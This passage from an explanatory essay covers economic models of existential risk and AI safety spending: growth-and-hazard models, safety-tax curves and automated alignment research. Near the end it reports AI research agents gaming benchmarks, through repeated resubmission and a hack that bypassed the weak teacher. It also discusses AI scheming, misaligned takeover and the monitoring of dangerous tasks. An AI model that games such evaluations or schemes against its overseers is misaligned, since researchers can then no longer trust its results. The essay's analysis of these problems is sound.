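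Low spending doesn't prove that people place little value on survival. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries may rely on one another to pay. Both problems could be worse for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion and a country that ignores the danger can profit from developing the technology faster. Sharing the cost would make more projects worthwhile. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, a program that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of countries.

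## Can safety spending keep risk down in a growing economy?

Jones considers a danger that arrives once, in an economy of fixed size. Most economies grow, and growth affects existential risk in two opposite ways. It brings dangerous technologies sooner, but it also makes people rich enough to pay for more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner modeled both effects in 2019 in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. He revised the model in 2020 and later rebuilt it with the economist Philip Trammell. Every version covers all technologies that could end civilization, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

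### Consumption against safety

Aschenbrenner assumes that the hazard rate is

δ = κ·C^ε·H^−β.

C is the world's total consumption. H is its total output of safety goods, which include anything that lowers the danger, from pollution control to laboratory containment, and κ is a constant. If consumption rises by 1%, the hazard rises by about ε percent. If safety output rises by 1%, the hazard falls by about β percent, so β is an elasticity of risk that stays constant, as on the Pareto curve. (The Greek letters here are Aschenbrenner's and have no connection with the same letters in earlier models.)

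The hazard depends on totals rather than on amounts per person. For example, the chance that an engineered virus escapes depends on how much hazardous biotechnology exists worldwide. Doubling both consumption and safety output therefore multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε−β). This is the *scale effect*, measured by ε − β.

Suppose society always gives safety the same share of its workers and scientists. Consumption and safety output per person then both grow at some rate g. If the population grows at rate n, both totals grow at g + n, and taking the logarithm of the hazard function and differentiating gives

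growth of δ = ε(g + n) − β(g + n) = (ε − β)(g + n).

Suppose g and n are both 1% a year and the hazard starts at 0.1% a year. If ε is 0.3 and β is 0.4, the hazard falls by 0.2% of its level each year. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then 0.001/0.002, or 0.5, so civilization has a 61% chance of lasting indefinitely. If ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3 instead, the hazard rises by 0.2% of its level each year. That change is too slow to notice within a lifetime, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is only 4%.

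Growth itself comes from research. If S scientists work on consumption technology and A is the stock of ideas they already have, they add S^λ·A^φ new ideas a year. The exponent λ is at most one, so doubling the number of scientists at most doubles their output. The exponent φ, which is below one, describes how much old ideas help people find new ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, S^λ/A^(1−φ). This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λn, because the number of scientists grows with the population, so ideas must grow at λn/(1 − φ). If 1% more ideas raise output per worker by α percent, then

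g = R·n, where R = αλ/(1 − φ).

R measures the returns to research. Safety has its own stock of ideas, which grows by the same rule and is the model's closest equivalent to cumulative safety effort, E. Comparing R with the scale effect gives three cases.

| Case | Safety's share of resources stays fixed | Society chooses the share |
|---|---|---|
| ε is below β | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero |
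| ε is above β, but (ε − β)/β is below R | Hazard grows without limit | Hazard can be contained |
| (ε − β)/β is above R | Hazard grows without limit | Catastrophe is certain |

The boundary of the last case follows from assuming that nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stays constant. Population growth still raises total consumption and total safety effort, which adds (ε − β)n to the growth rate of the hazard. Better safety technology subtracts βg, or βRn. The hazard therefore keeps rising if (ε − β)/β exceeds R. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, the hazard can fall if R is above one third. With ε at 0.9, R must be above 2, the top of the range that Aschenbrenner considers plausible.

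In the last case, halting population growth would leave the hazard at a high constant level, because safety technology eventually stops improving without a growing number of researchers. Letting consumption shrink forever would contain the hazard, but people would become so poor that they would prefer not to live. Aschenbrenner thinks the middle case is the most likely, though he finds the last one "surprisingly possible".

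### Why richer people buy more safety

In the middle case, a fixed share of resources isn't enough, so survival depends on people devoting a growing share to safety. Aschenbrenner expects them to do this because extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, while being alive to enjoy it does not. The parameter γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Doubling consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ. Jones's spending model set γ to 2.

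If γ is above 1, the value of life rises faster than consumption. At a γ of 2, doubling the consumption of people who are already well off roughly doubles their concern for safety, as would cutting the rate at which they discount the future from 2% to 1% a year. At a γ of 1.1, doubling consumption has only the same effect as cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1.87%. If γ is 1 or less, people in the middle case still move resources into safety, but too slowly for civilization to last.

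Aschenbrenner simulated the middle case with γ at 1.5, ε at 0.4, β at 0.3 and a hazard of 0.1% a year today. Society weighs spending on safety against consumption, with a discount rate of 2%. The hazard rises for hundreds of years before it falls, and the chance of long-run survival from today is 19.3%. If the population grows at 2% instead of 1% for the next 30 years, the economy stays permanently larger and survival rises to 20.8%. For centuries, people would see only that faster growth had increased the danger. Long-run survival still improves because richer people shift spending to safety sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that we want to reach this shift quickly because every year before it carries some risk.

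A temporary boom has the opposite effect. In another simulation, 40 years of faster population growth followed by 40 years of none left the population no larger than it would have been anyway. The probability of survival fell by 0.17 percentage points because the boom temporarily raised the hazard without making people permanently richer.

### The rise and fall of risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced the two sectors with a single choice. A is now the highest consumption that technology allows, and it grows at a constant rate g. Society keeps a share x of this potential for consumption, so C = Ax, and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

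δ = κ·A^a·x^b.

(The paper writes α and β for a and b, but the first model already uses those letters.) Better technology always raises the hazard unless society gives up more consumption. With the values in the paper's simulation, a = 1 and b = 2, giving up the first 1% of consumption lowers the hazard by about 2%, and a tenfold reduction would require giving up 68%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is larger than a. Replacing x with C/A gives a hazard of κ·A^(a−b)·C^b, so a society that freezes its consumption and puts all further growth into safety becomes safer. If b were smaller than a, the hazard would rise even then, and only falling consumption could save civilization.

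At first, society is poor and sacrifices no consumption for safety, so the hazard grows at a·g. Later it starts to sacrifice some, and the hazard peaks and declines. Economists call this shape a *Kuznets curve* and use it to describe pollution that rises while a country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air.

Whether the decline is fast enough depends on γ. Once society has begun to make sacrifices, the last 1% of consumption it gives up must cost as much as the risk it removes is worth. An extra dollar is worth C^−γ, so giving up 1% of consumption costs an amount proportional to C × C^−γ, or C^(1−γ). It lowers the hazard by b percent, which is worth b·δ·V, where V is the discounted value of civilization's future. Setting the two equal gives

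δ = C^(1−γ)/(b·V).

If γ is above 1, satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, and so does V. The hazard then falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard shrinks exponentially and the area under its curve is finite. If γ equals 1, V grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival because the area under 1/t is infinite. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as C^(1−γ) and the hazard settles at a constant level. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ exceeds 1. This holds at any positive discount rate, so people don't need to care much about distant generations for civilization to survive.

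The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, with technology growing at 2% a year. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and reaches a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the chance of survival from today is about 65%. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, the world would skip a decade of risk, or a cumulative hazard of about 0.011. This would multiply the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it by 0.7 percentage points. Eliminating all existential risk for the next ten years without any extra growth would have the same effect.

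Both simulations start from a hazard of 0.1% today, but the chance of survival is 19% in the first and 65% in the second. The cumulative hazards are about 1.6 and 0.43, because the hazard takes far longer to fall in the first simulation. An estimate of today's risk is therefore of very little use for predicting survival in these models.

Containing the hazard is also expensive. With the second simulation's values, the share of potential consumption that people keep eventually falls by 1.2% a year, so it halves about every 58 years. Actual consumption still grows, but at 0.8% a year instead of 2%. In the very long run, nearly everything the economy could produce goes to safety, and the hazard falls by only 0.4% of its level each year.

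The model also implies that society should spend nothing on safety until about 2049, a feature Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "potentially unappealing". This feature has the same cause as the zero budgets in Jones's model. A hazard function that is infinitely steep at zero spending would remove it without changing the long-run results.

### Does faster growth raise or lower the total risk?

The benefit of a ten-year leap depends on what causes the danger. *State risk* comes from being at a certain level of technology. A world with nuclear weapons faces some chance of nuclear war each year, even if nobody invents anything new. *Transition risk* comes from moving to a new level, as when researchers run an experiment nobody has tried before. Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and applies it to AI, where a deployed model creates state risk and training a more capable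 one creates transition risk.

With state risk alone, faster growth can't raise the long-run probability of catastrophe as long as all technologies speed up together. Total risk is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Moving through a level twice as fast halves the risk from that level. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration.

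Stagnation makes an eventual catastrophe certain in this model because the hazard never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly returning the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs each time, and a catastrophe would eventually be practically inevitable. With the second simulation's values, catastrophe is also certain if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time, even though such growth would still make people richer forever.

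However, faster growth can shorten civilization's expected life if γ is below 1. If γ is 0.5 and the other values are unchanged, the hazard eventually settles at 0.5% a year, and civilization can then expect to last another 200 years. A society that stopped growing at today's hazard of 0.1% a year could expect to last 1,000 years.

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard function by (speed of progress)^z, where z is the exponent they call ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^z but halves the time spent at each level, so it multiplies the total risk at that level by 2^(z−1). If z is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk no matter when people develop it. Speed then has no effect on the total risk, although stopping forever would avoid all later risks. Jones made this assumption in earlier work that compares developing technology to Russian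 roulette. If z is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

A policy response can reverse this. Suppose z = 1.5, b = 2 and γ = 1.5, and society has already begun to make sacrifices. If policy stayed the same, a short burst of progress at twice the normal speed would multiply the yearly hazard by 2.8 and the total risk over the burst by 1.4. But the planner in the model responds to the greater danger by cutting consumption by about a third. The yearly hazard then rises by only 23%, and because the burst takes half as long, the total risk falls by 38%.

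That result depends partly on whether one safety measure can cover several risks at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses protects against many biological experiments as easily as against one, so safety costs less per experiment when many run at the same time. Protective equipment offers no such saving if every laboratory has to buy its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's function assumes the first kind of safety measure, and they acknowledge that it overstates the saving.

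In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that acceleration usually lowers long-run risk unless policy fails badly or acceleration itself creates enough risk. In the December 2025 version, they instead treat state risk and transition risk as a tradeoff and discuss the growth rate that minimizes total risk, which they describe as "typically positive" and possibly high. Below that rate, faster growth gives people more consumption and more safety. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate can be finite because faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. The safest rate remains above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

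In this invented example, z equals 2. At today's speed, state risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk is 0.025% a year. The table shows the risk the world faces while making as much progress as it now makes in a year.

| Speed compared with today | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.200% | 0.013% | 0.213% |
| Same | 0.100% | 0.025% | 0.125% |
| Double | 0.050% | 0.050% | 0.100% |
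| Four times | 0.025% | 0.100% | 0.125% |

Doubling the speed of progress is safest here. If transition risk at today's speed were 0.4% instead, halving the speed would be safest. When z is 2, slowing down a little lowers total risk whenever today's transition risk is larger than today's state risk. People who accept the model can therefore disagree about whether to speed up or slow down because they disagree about which risk is larger.

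### How much depends on the assumptions

Aschenbrenner and Trammell chose both hazard functions because they are simple and resemble functions used in models of pollution, and did not derive them from data. Both functions let the hazard fall to zero if society gives up enough. If a hazard of 0.01% a year were instead irreducible, catastrophe would eventually be certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that under any constant background hazard, the expected remaining life is one divided by the hazard, which here is 10,000 years. Getting through a dangerous period faster would still be worthwhile, but it could no longer secure an indefinite future.

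Trammell and Aschenbrenner show in an appendix that their main results for state risk don't require this particular function. They accept that other plausible models might overturn those results, in which case only evidence could show which model is right. That evidence will be hard to get. Aschenbrenner points out that if the curve rises for centuries, nobody alive today could check whether it later falls.

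The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the danger is temporary. If it isn't, lowering the risk this century doesn't secure a long future, because later centuries will be just as dangerous. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the danger is temporary. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's first model ties the hazard to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from advancing technology. People who lose interest in consumption would not necessarily stop developing dangerous technology.

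Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, withstands this criticism, but the model answers only part of it. Safety still comes from giving up consumption, and b still has to exceed a. A weapon that a small laboratory could build would remain dangerous however much consumption everyone else gave up, unless the money paid for effective defenses or enforcement. Wealth won't end the period of danger if those defenses don't improve fast enough.

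Carl Shulman makes a more basic objection. A comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes him as saying that Aschenbrenner treats policy as "a global collective utility-maximizing decision". He thinks competition and failures to coordinate matter more than how much people consume. A government will develop dangerous weapons if it fears a rival, even if its citizens are rich and would gladly pay for safety. The same is true of a company that could lose its market by waiting.

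Aschenbrenner partly anticipated this objection, and he agrees that safety is a global public good in which real governments probably underinvest. But his model covers centuries, and nobody can predict what institutions will exist over that time. He expects them to aim for something like the best policy. Even perfect institutions would be limited by how much an impatient public cares about the future, and the simulation describes that limit. This is a fair defense of the model as a description of what is possible, but it gives little reason to expect that outcome.

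Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which faster growth is fatal because safety doesn't respond to it. Suppose the hazard at time t is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + t)^−2, where the second factor represents safety measures that improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

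They conclude that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if policy fails severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They don't estimate how severe the failure would have to be. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy is far from the best one, even for a government that discounts the future at ordinary rates.

### Does a model of all technology apply to AI?

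The growth models describe the effect of speeding up everything at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speeding up vaccine research while slowing research on engineering viruses may well lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down both. They say their results aren't an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* likewise suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years in which protective technologies advance ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

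Faster progress in AI alone is closer to the example with fixed safety measures. If alignment research takes a certain number of years no matter how capable AI is, then faster AI leaves less of it done when the danger arrives. If AI can do most of the alignment research, safety speeds up too, which is closer to the balanced acceleration the model assumes.

The timescale is another difficulty. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a participant named riceissa asked whether we can learn anything about AI from curves that span centuries. In the simulations, people turn to safety over many decades as their incomes grow by 1% or 2% a year. If AI becomes dangerous within a decade, incomes will have grown by perhaps a fifth by then, too little to greatly change what people want.

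AI might also make growth much faster. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest that full automation could push economic growth toward the growth rate of computing power, historically 20–30% a year. But they argue that such growth requires people to hand over important decisions to AI, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, and that people could no longer interfere afterward. The growth models depend on society becoming rich and then choosing more safety. If Growiec and Prettner are right, full automation could make people rich but leave them unable to make that choice.

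Growiec and Prettner write the probability of doom as

p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ the chance that a takeover brings a misaligned AI to power. The last factor, p₄, is the chance that an AI that starts out aligned can't correct its goals when circumstances change. For example, it might keep pursuing rapid growth after the side effects have become deadly. The model uses a hazard rate for survival because catastrophe can come long after the takeover.

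If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of doom is 18.75%. If safety research halves p₃, the chance falls only to 15.6%, because many of the AIs that this research aligns at first go wrong later. Halving p₄ as well brings it down to 10.9%. Safety research that covers only the moment of takeover may therefore remove much less risk than it seems to. These values are illustrative, as are the ones Growiec and Prettner use to reproduce well-known estimates of p(doom). No experts have estimated the four probabilities separately.

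Growiec and Prettner find that a planner who can't reduce the risk to zero may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This result reverses only if satisfaction from consumption has no upper limit, because the gains from explosive growth can then outweigh the chance of extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, an upper limit on satisfaction makes long-run survival possible. The same assumption therefore makes growth look good for safety over centuries and makes a sudden, risky jump in growth look unwise.

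State risk from other technologies is still a reason not to delay AI forever, since advanced AI might help to end it. Ord estimates existential risk this century at one in six overall and one in ten from AI, which leaves about 7% for everything else if the risks are independent. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.7 percentage points per decade. Even if safe AI would immediately eliminate all the other risks, a ten-year delay would raise the chance of survival if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.7 points.

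## What if more capable AI needs more safety work?

A difficulty distribution treats the necessary safety work, D, as a fixed amount that people can finish. This assumption suits fire safety better than computer security, because fire-resistant materials protect a large building about as well as a small one, while each advance in computing gives attackers new ways into computer systems. AI safety may be more like computer security. Methods that keep a chatbot safe may fail on a system that runs a company or designs its own successor, so the necessary work may increase with AI capability, K.

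In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to describe both situations. The *safety requirement* is the cumulative effort that keeps risk below a chosen level at a given capability. The *safety tax* is the ratio of that requirement to what people have invested in capability. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines the term more narrowly, as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned. According to the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax, for example through agreements, and lowering it through better methods.

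### Problems solved once and problems that keep growing

Error-correcting codes let people recover a message from a noisy signal, and once someone had invented them, engineers could keep using them with little further effort. Cotton-Barratt calls such problems *once-and-done*. The requirement stops rising when someone finds the solution, and the tax shrinks as investment in capability grows. With *ongoing* problems such as computer security, the requirement keeps rising. Most real problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes always make systems slightly less efficient, and many individual security holes can be fixed completely.

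Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then fall to a long-run level. A technology too weak to do harm needs little safety work. At maturity, when nothing important is left to discover, the tax is constant and covers only running the technology safely. In between, it also covers the research needed to learn how to do so.

He thinks the height of the peak matters most to whether developers can agree to pay the tax. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to agree on, while a peak at which safety needs 1,000 times as much investment as capability would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is also harder to handle than a gradual one. Suppose the tax is 10% when developers have invested $10 billion in capability and 50% when they have invested $20 billion. The total safety investment required grows from $1 billion to $10 billion, so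 developers must spend $9 billion on safety while they spend the second $10 billion on capability. They spend 90 cents on safety per dollar of capability during that period, although the tax never exceeds 50%.

### How fast does effort have to grow?

The simplest formula for a rising requirement is a power law,

E*(K) = c·K^κ,

where E* is the safety requirement and c is a constant. (The exponent κ has no connection with the constant of the same name in Aschenbrenner's hazard function.) If we measure capability by the total investment in it, the safety tax is E*/K, or c·K^(κ−1). A κ of 0 describes a problem that people solve once, a κ of 1 gives a constant tax, and a κ above 1 gives a tax that rises without limit. A single power law can't produce a peak, because the requirement must grow faster than capability investment before the peak and more slowly just after it. Each value of κ therefore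 describes only one stretch of the curve.

In a hypothetical example, capability triples every year and cumulative safety effort grows by 50% a year. The required effort grows by a factor of 3^κ a year, so actual effort keeps up only if κ is below ln 1.5/ln 3, or about 0.37. The table assumes that effort starts at twice the required level.

| κ | Yearly growth of the requirement | Effort after five years, as a multiple of the requirement |
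|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5.1 |
| 0.37 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 200% | 0.06 |

At a κ of 0.5, the twofold margin lasts just under five years, and at a κ of 1 it lasts one year. Growth of 50% a year is also hard to sustain, because E is a running total. A field that puts in the same effort every year doubles its total in the second year but adds only 11% in the tenth. If capability keeps tripling, such a field eventually falls behind at any κ above zero.

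The hazard function from the growth models implies the same law. Replace consumption with capability and safety output with cumulative effort:

δ = a·K^ε·E^−β.

Holding δ at a chosen level and solving for E gives E = (a/δ)^(1/β)·K^(ε/β), so κ = ε/β. Aschenbrenner's simulation used an ε of 0.4 and a β of 0.3, which make κ 1.33. If capability triples every year, effort has to more than quadruple each year to keep the hazard steady. Even with the safer values of 0.3 for ε and 0.4 for β, κ is 0.75 and effort has to grow by 128% a year. In his model, the hazard fell with the safer values because safety output grew as fast as consumption. Neither pair of values is an estimate for AI.

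If the difficulty D has a Pareto distribution and rises with capability as K^κ, the chance that the problem is unsolved is proportional to (K^κ/E)^α. This formula matches the hazard function with β = α and ε = ακ, but it gives a one-time probability, not a hazard rate.

People can choose different levels of risk, so Cotton-Barratt draws a set of contours, each showing the effort that keeps risk at one level as capability grows. With the hazard function above, cutting the hazard tenfold at the same capability takes ten times the effort if β is 1, and more than 2,000 times if β is 0.3.

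He expects the contours to lie close together when people understand a problem well, and far apart when they have little idea how hard it is. If D is log-uniform between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, as in an earlier example, lowering the chance of failure from 50% to 10% takes 16 times as much effort. If people knew that D was between 10,000 and 20,000, the same reduction would take only 1.3 times as much. The contours may move closer together as people learn how hard the problem is.

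Developers' current safety effort is easier to measure than the effort they need. According to Gan, safety made up about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for other research, including safety, a ratio of about 6%. Its proposal would change the shares to 19% and 11%, a ratio of 58%. Nobody knows whether either ratio is enough. If κ is above 1, any fixed ratio eventually becomes too low.

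### When does the tax peak for AI?

Cotton-Barratt expects the AI safety tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks a system only about as good as people at research and planning has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to build an independent power base, and secretly running a leading AI lab would take enormous amounts of compute. It might try to steer an existing AI company from within, but a company that watches for this has a good chance of noticing.

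He expects the tax to have fallen by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the general theory of alignment and developers will have had a lot of practice. He thinks it should eventually be possible to design AI systems that think safely by construction and need little supervision.

The middle period is dangerous partly because AI may automate some kinds of research long before others. Before this period, automation advances at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. Strong superintelligence could probably automate every field well. In between, AI may be superhuman at capability research but still poor at safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure and judging which approaches are safe may take philosophical skill that AI acquires later.

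AI is unusual among dangerous technologies because better AI might help people do more research and negotiate treaties. Suppose the tax is 10%, and automation then lets each dollar of capability research achieve 50 times as much and each dollar of safety research ten times as much. For the same progress in capability and safety, the tax rises to 50%. If safety research gained 50-fold and capability research tenfold, the tax would fall to 2%. Cotton-Barratt therefore favors speeding up the uses of AI that make people safer, including tools that help companies and governments agree to a high tax.

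Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. The fall after the peak depends on surviving the peak, and he acknowledges that a new kind of AI could make earlier methods useless. Gan's scenario has a similar shape. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the climb from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts, and there is no danger afterward. Gan assumes this pattern rather than deriving it from evidence.

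*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets a report by the evaluation organization METR as showing that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's estimates range from 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the invented example, doubling the pace makes capability grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Safety effort that grows by 50% a year then keeps up only if κ is below 0.18. To keep up at a κ of 0.37, effort would have to grow by 125% a year.

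### Paying the tax only where it matters

In a competitive market, a company that pays a high safety tax can lose customers to one that doesn't. One 2026 proposal for avoiding this is to reserve expensive safety measures for the tasks that could lead to catastrophe, perhaps fewer than 1% of all tasks. If a share f of an AI system's work costs m times as much as usual, total cost rises by a fraction f·(m − 1). Making 0.1% of the work 100 times as expensive adds about 10% to the total, while doing the same to 1% of the work nearly doubles it. The added cost therefore depends heavily on how narrowly developers can define the dangerous tasks.

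The expensive version could be an ordinary model under very close monitoring, or a separate model that is built to be transparent and is tested more heavily. Some tasks are obvious candidates for it, such as training and deploying frontier models. Developers can also arrange work to concentrate dangerous powers in a few places, much as companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account.

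Saving effort this way depends on recognizing the dangerous tasks. Suppose a screening system catches tasks that carry 90% of the risk, and intensive treatment makes those tasks 100 times safer. The remaining risk is 10.9% of the original, nearly all of it from tasks the system missed. Treatment that made the caught tasks 1,000 times safer would lower this only to 10.1%. A misaligned AI might also look for ways to do harm through tasks that seem routine.

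Concentrating the tax lowers the cost of using safety measures that already work. It does less to fund the research needed to find such measures, and that research may be most of the safety work required at the peak.

### When AI does the safety research

AI could increase safety effort far faster than hiring people could. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as a model trained on correct answers.

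Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The copies worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour, including compute for experiments.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a broader set of problems. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery of users, in small models. The methods worked for all ten, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding experiments, compared with $150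 an hour for a human researcher.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But the experiment shows that AI can search cheaply through many candidate methods when a benchmark can score them.

A further test comes closer to what companies would need, because a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, which covered only the ten failures.

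Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, but in all these experiments people had already chosen the benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that had to create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

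Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects some types of alignment work to be automated before others. Running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as running capability experiments, so AI should learn to do both at about the same time. Conceptual research, which includes deciding what to measure and what alignment means, is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress. The third type is the engineering work of making a particular system more aligned, such as auditing its training data. He thinks that if AI could do the conceptual research well, the alignment problem would be approximately solved, since AI could then prepare the automation of everything else.

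### What limits automated safety research

Some experiments take time no matter how many researchers work on them. Chen and colleagues gave each method about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so an agent working for 48 hours could try at most 96 methods in sequence. Some dangerous behavior may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. If each test took three days, 96 tests in sequence would take more than nine months. More agents could run tests side by side, but they couldn't use the result of one test to design the next. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

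The experiments also need compute. Gan assumes that at safety's current share of compute, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from the models they are already running. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and a tenfold increase to 50% only doubles the rate of learning.

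People also have to check the results. If AI does 90% of the work on safety research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, safety research becomes ten times as fast. If AI does 98% of the work on capability research, it becomes 50 times as fast. These multipliers raised the safety tax from 10% to 50% in the earlier example. A fairly small difference in how much work needs human judgment can make the tax several times as high.

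*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks on alignment research done by AIs may fail even if the AIs aren't deliberately sabotaging it. Training rewards AIs for research that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice. Later experiments expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but developers might discover a mistake in alignment research only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

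Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. They describe ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but share an assumption about how AI behaves. If each paper's test had an independent 50% chance of missing a dangerous model, all ten would miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if there were also a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong and makes every test useless, all ten would miss it about 10% of the time.

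Like the inadequate techniques that Martin warns about, such errors could raise the risk of catastrophe even as researchers get closer to a solution. In the first example of a risk curve, the problem had a 60% chance of being unsolved, q was 50%, r was 2%, and the risk was 30.8%. Suppose automated research lowers the chance that the problem is unsolved to 40%, but leads developers to believe they have solved it when they haven't. They no longer hold back, and q rises to 80%. The risk is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 2%, or 33.2%.

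The AI agents doing the research may also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its problem, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how an agent in the earlier experiment noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers caught this hack and disqualified it. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents are not good enough at locating such hacks, which limits how much of the checking people can hand over to them.

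In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says people have "a real shot" at automating this work safely. They would need to evaluate research that they can't test directly, and either prevent AI from scheming against them or get good work out of it even if it does. They would also need to set aside enough time, compute and staff. He thinks they could plausibly fail at any of these.

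### What happens to the value of early work

A rising requirement reduces the value of early work even if none of that work becomes obsolete. Suppose the requirement is 10,000 researcher-years today, capability triples yearly and κ is 0.5. In five years the requirement will be about 156,000 researcher-years. A researcher-year of work done today meets 0.01% of the current requirement but will meet only about 0.0006% of the later one.

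Some early safety work will also stop applying. In Gan's model, the value of a unit of lasting safety knowledge equals the total remaining hazard, because it reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. If knowledge loses value as AI becomes more capable, later hazard counts toward that value only to the extent that the knowledge still applies. The table uses invented cumulative hazards of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 for each of four successive years.

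| When people gain the knowledge | Hazard it applies to, if all of it lasts | Hazard it applies to, if half is lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Just before year 1 | 0.450 | 0.163 |
| Just before year 2 | 0.400 | 0.225 |
| Just before year 3 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Just before year 4 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

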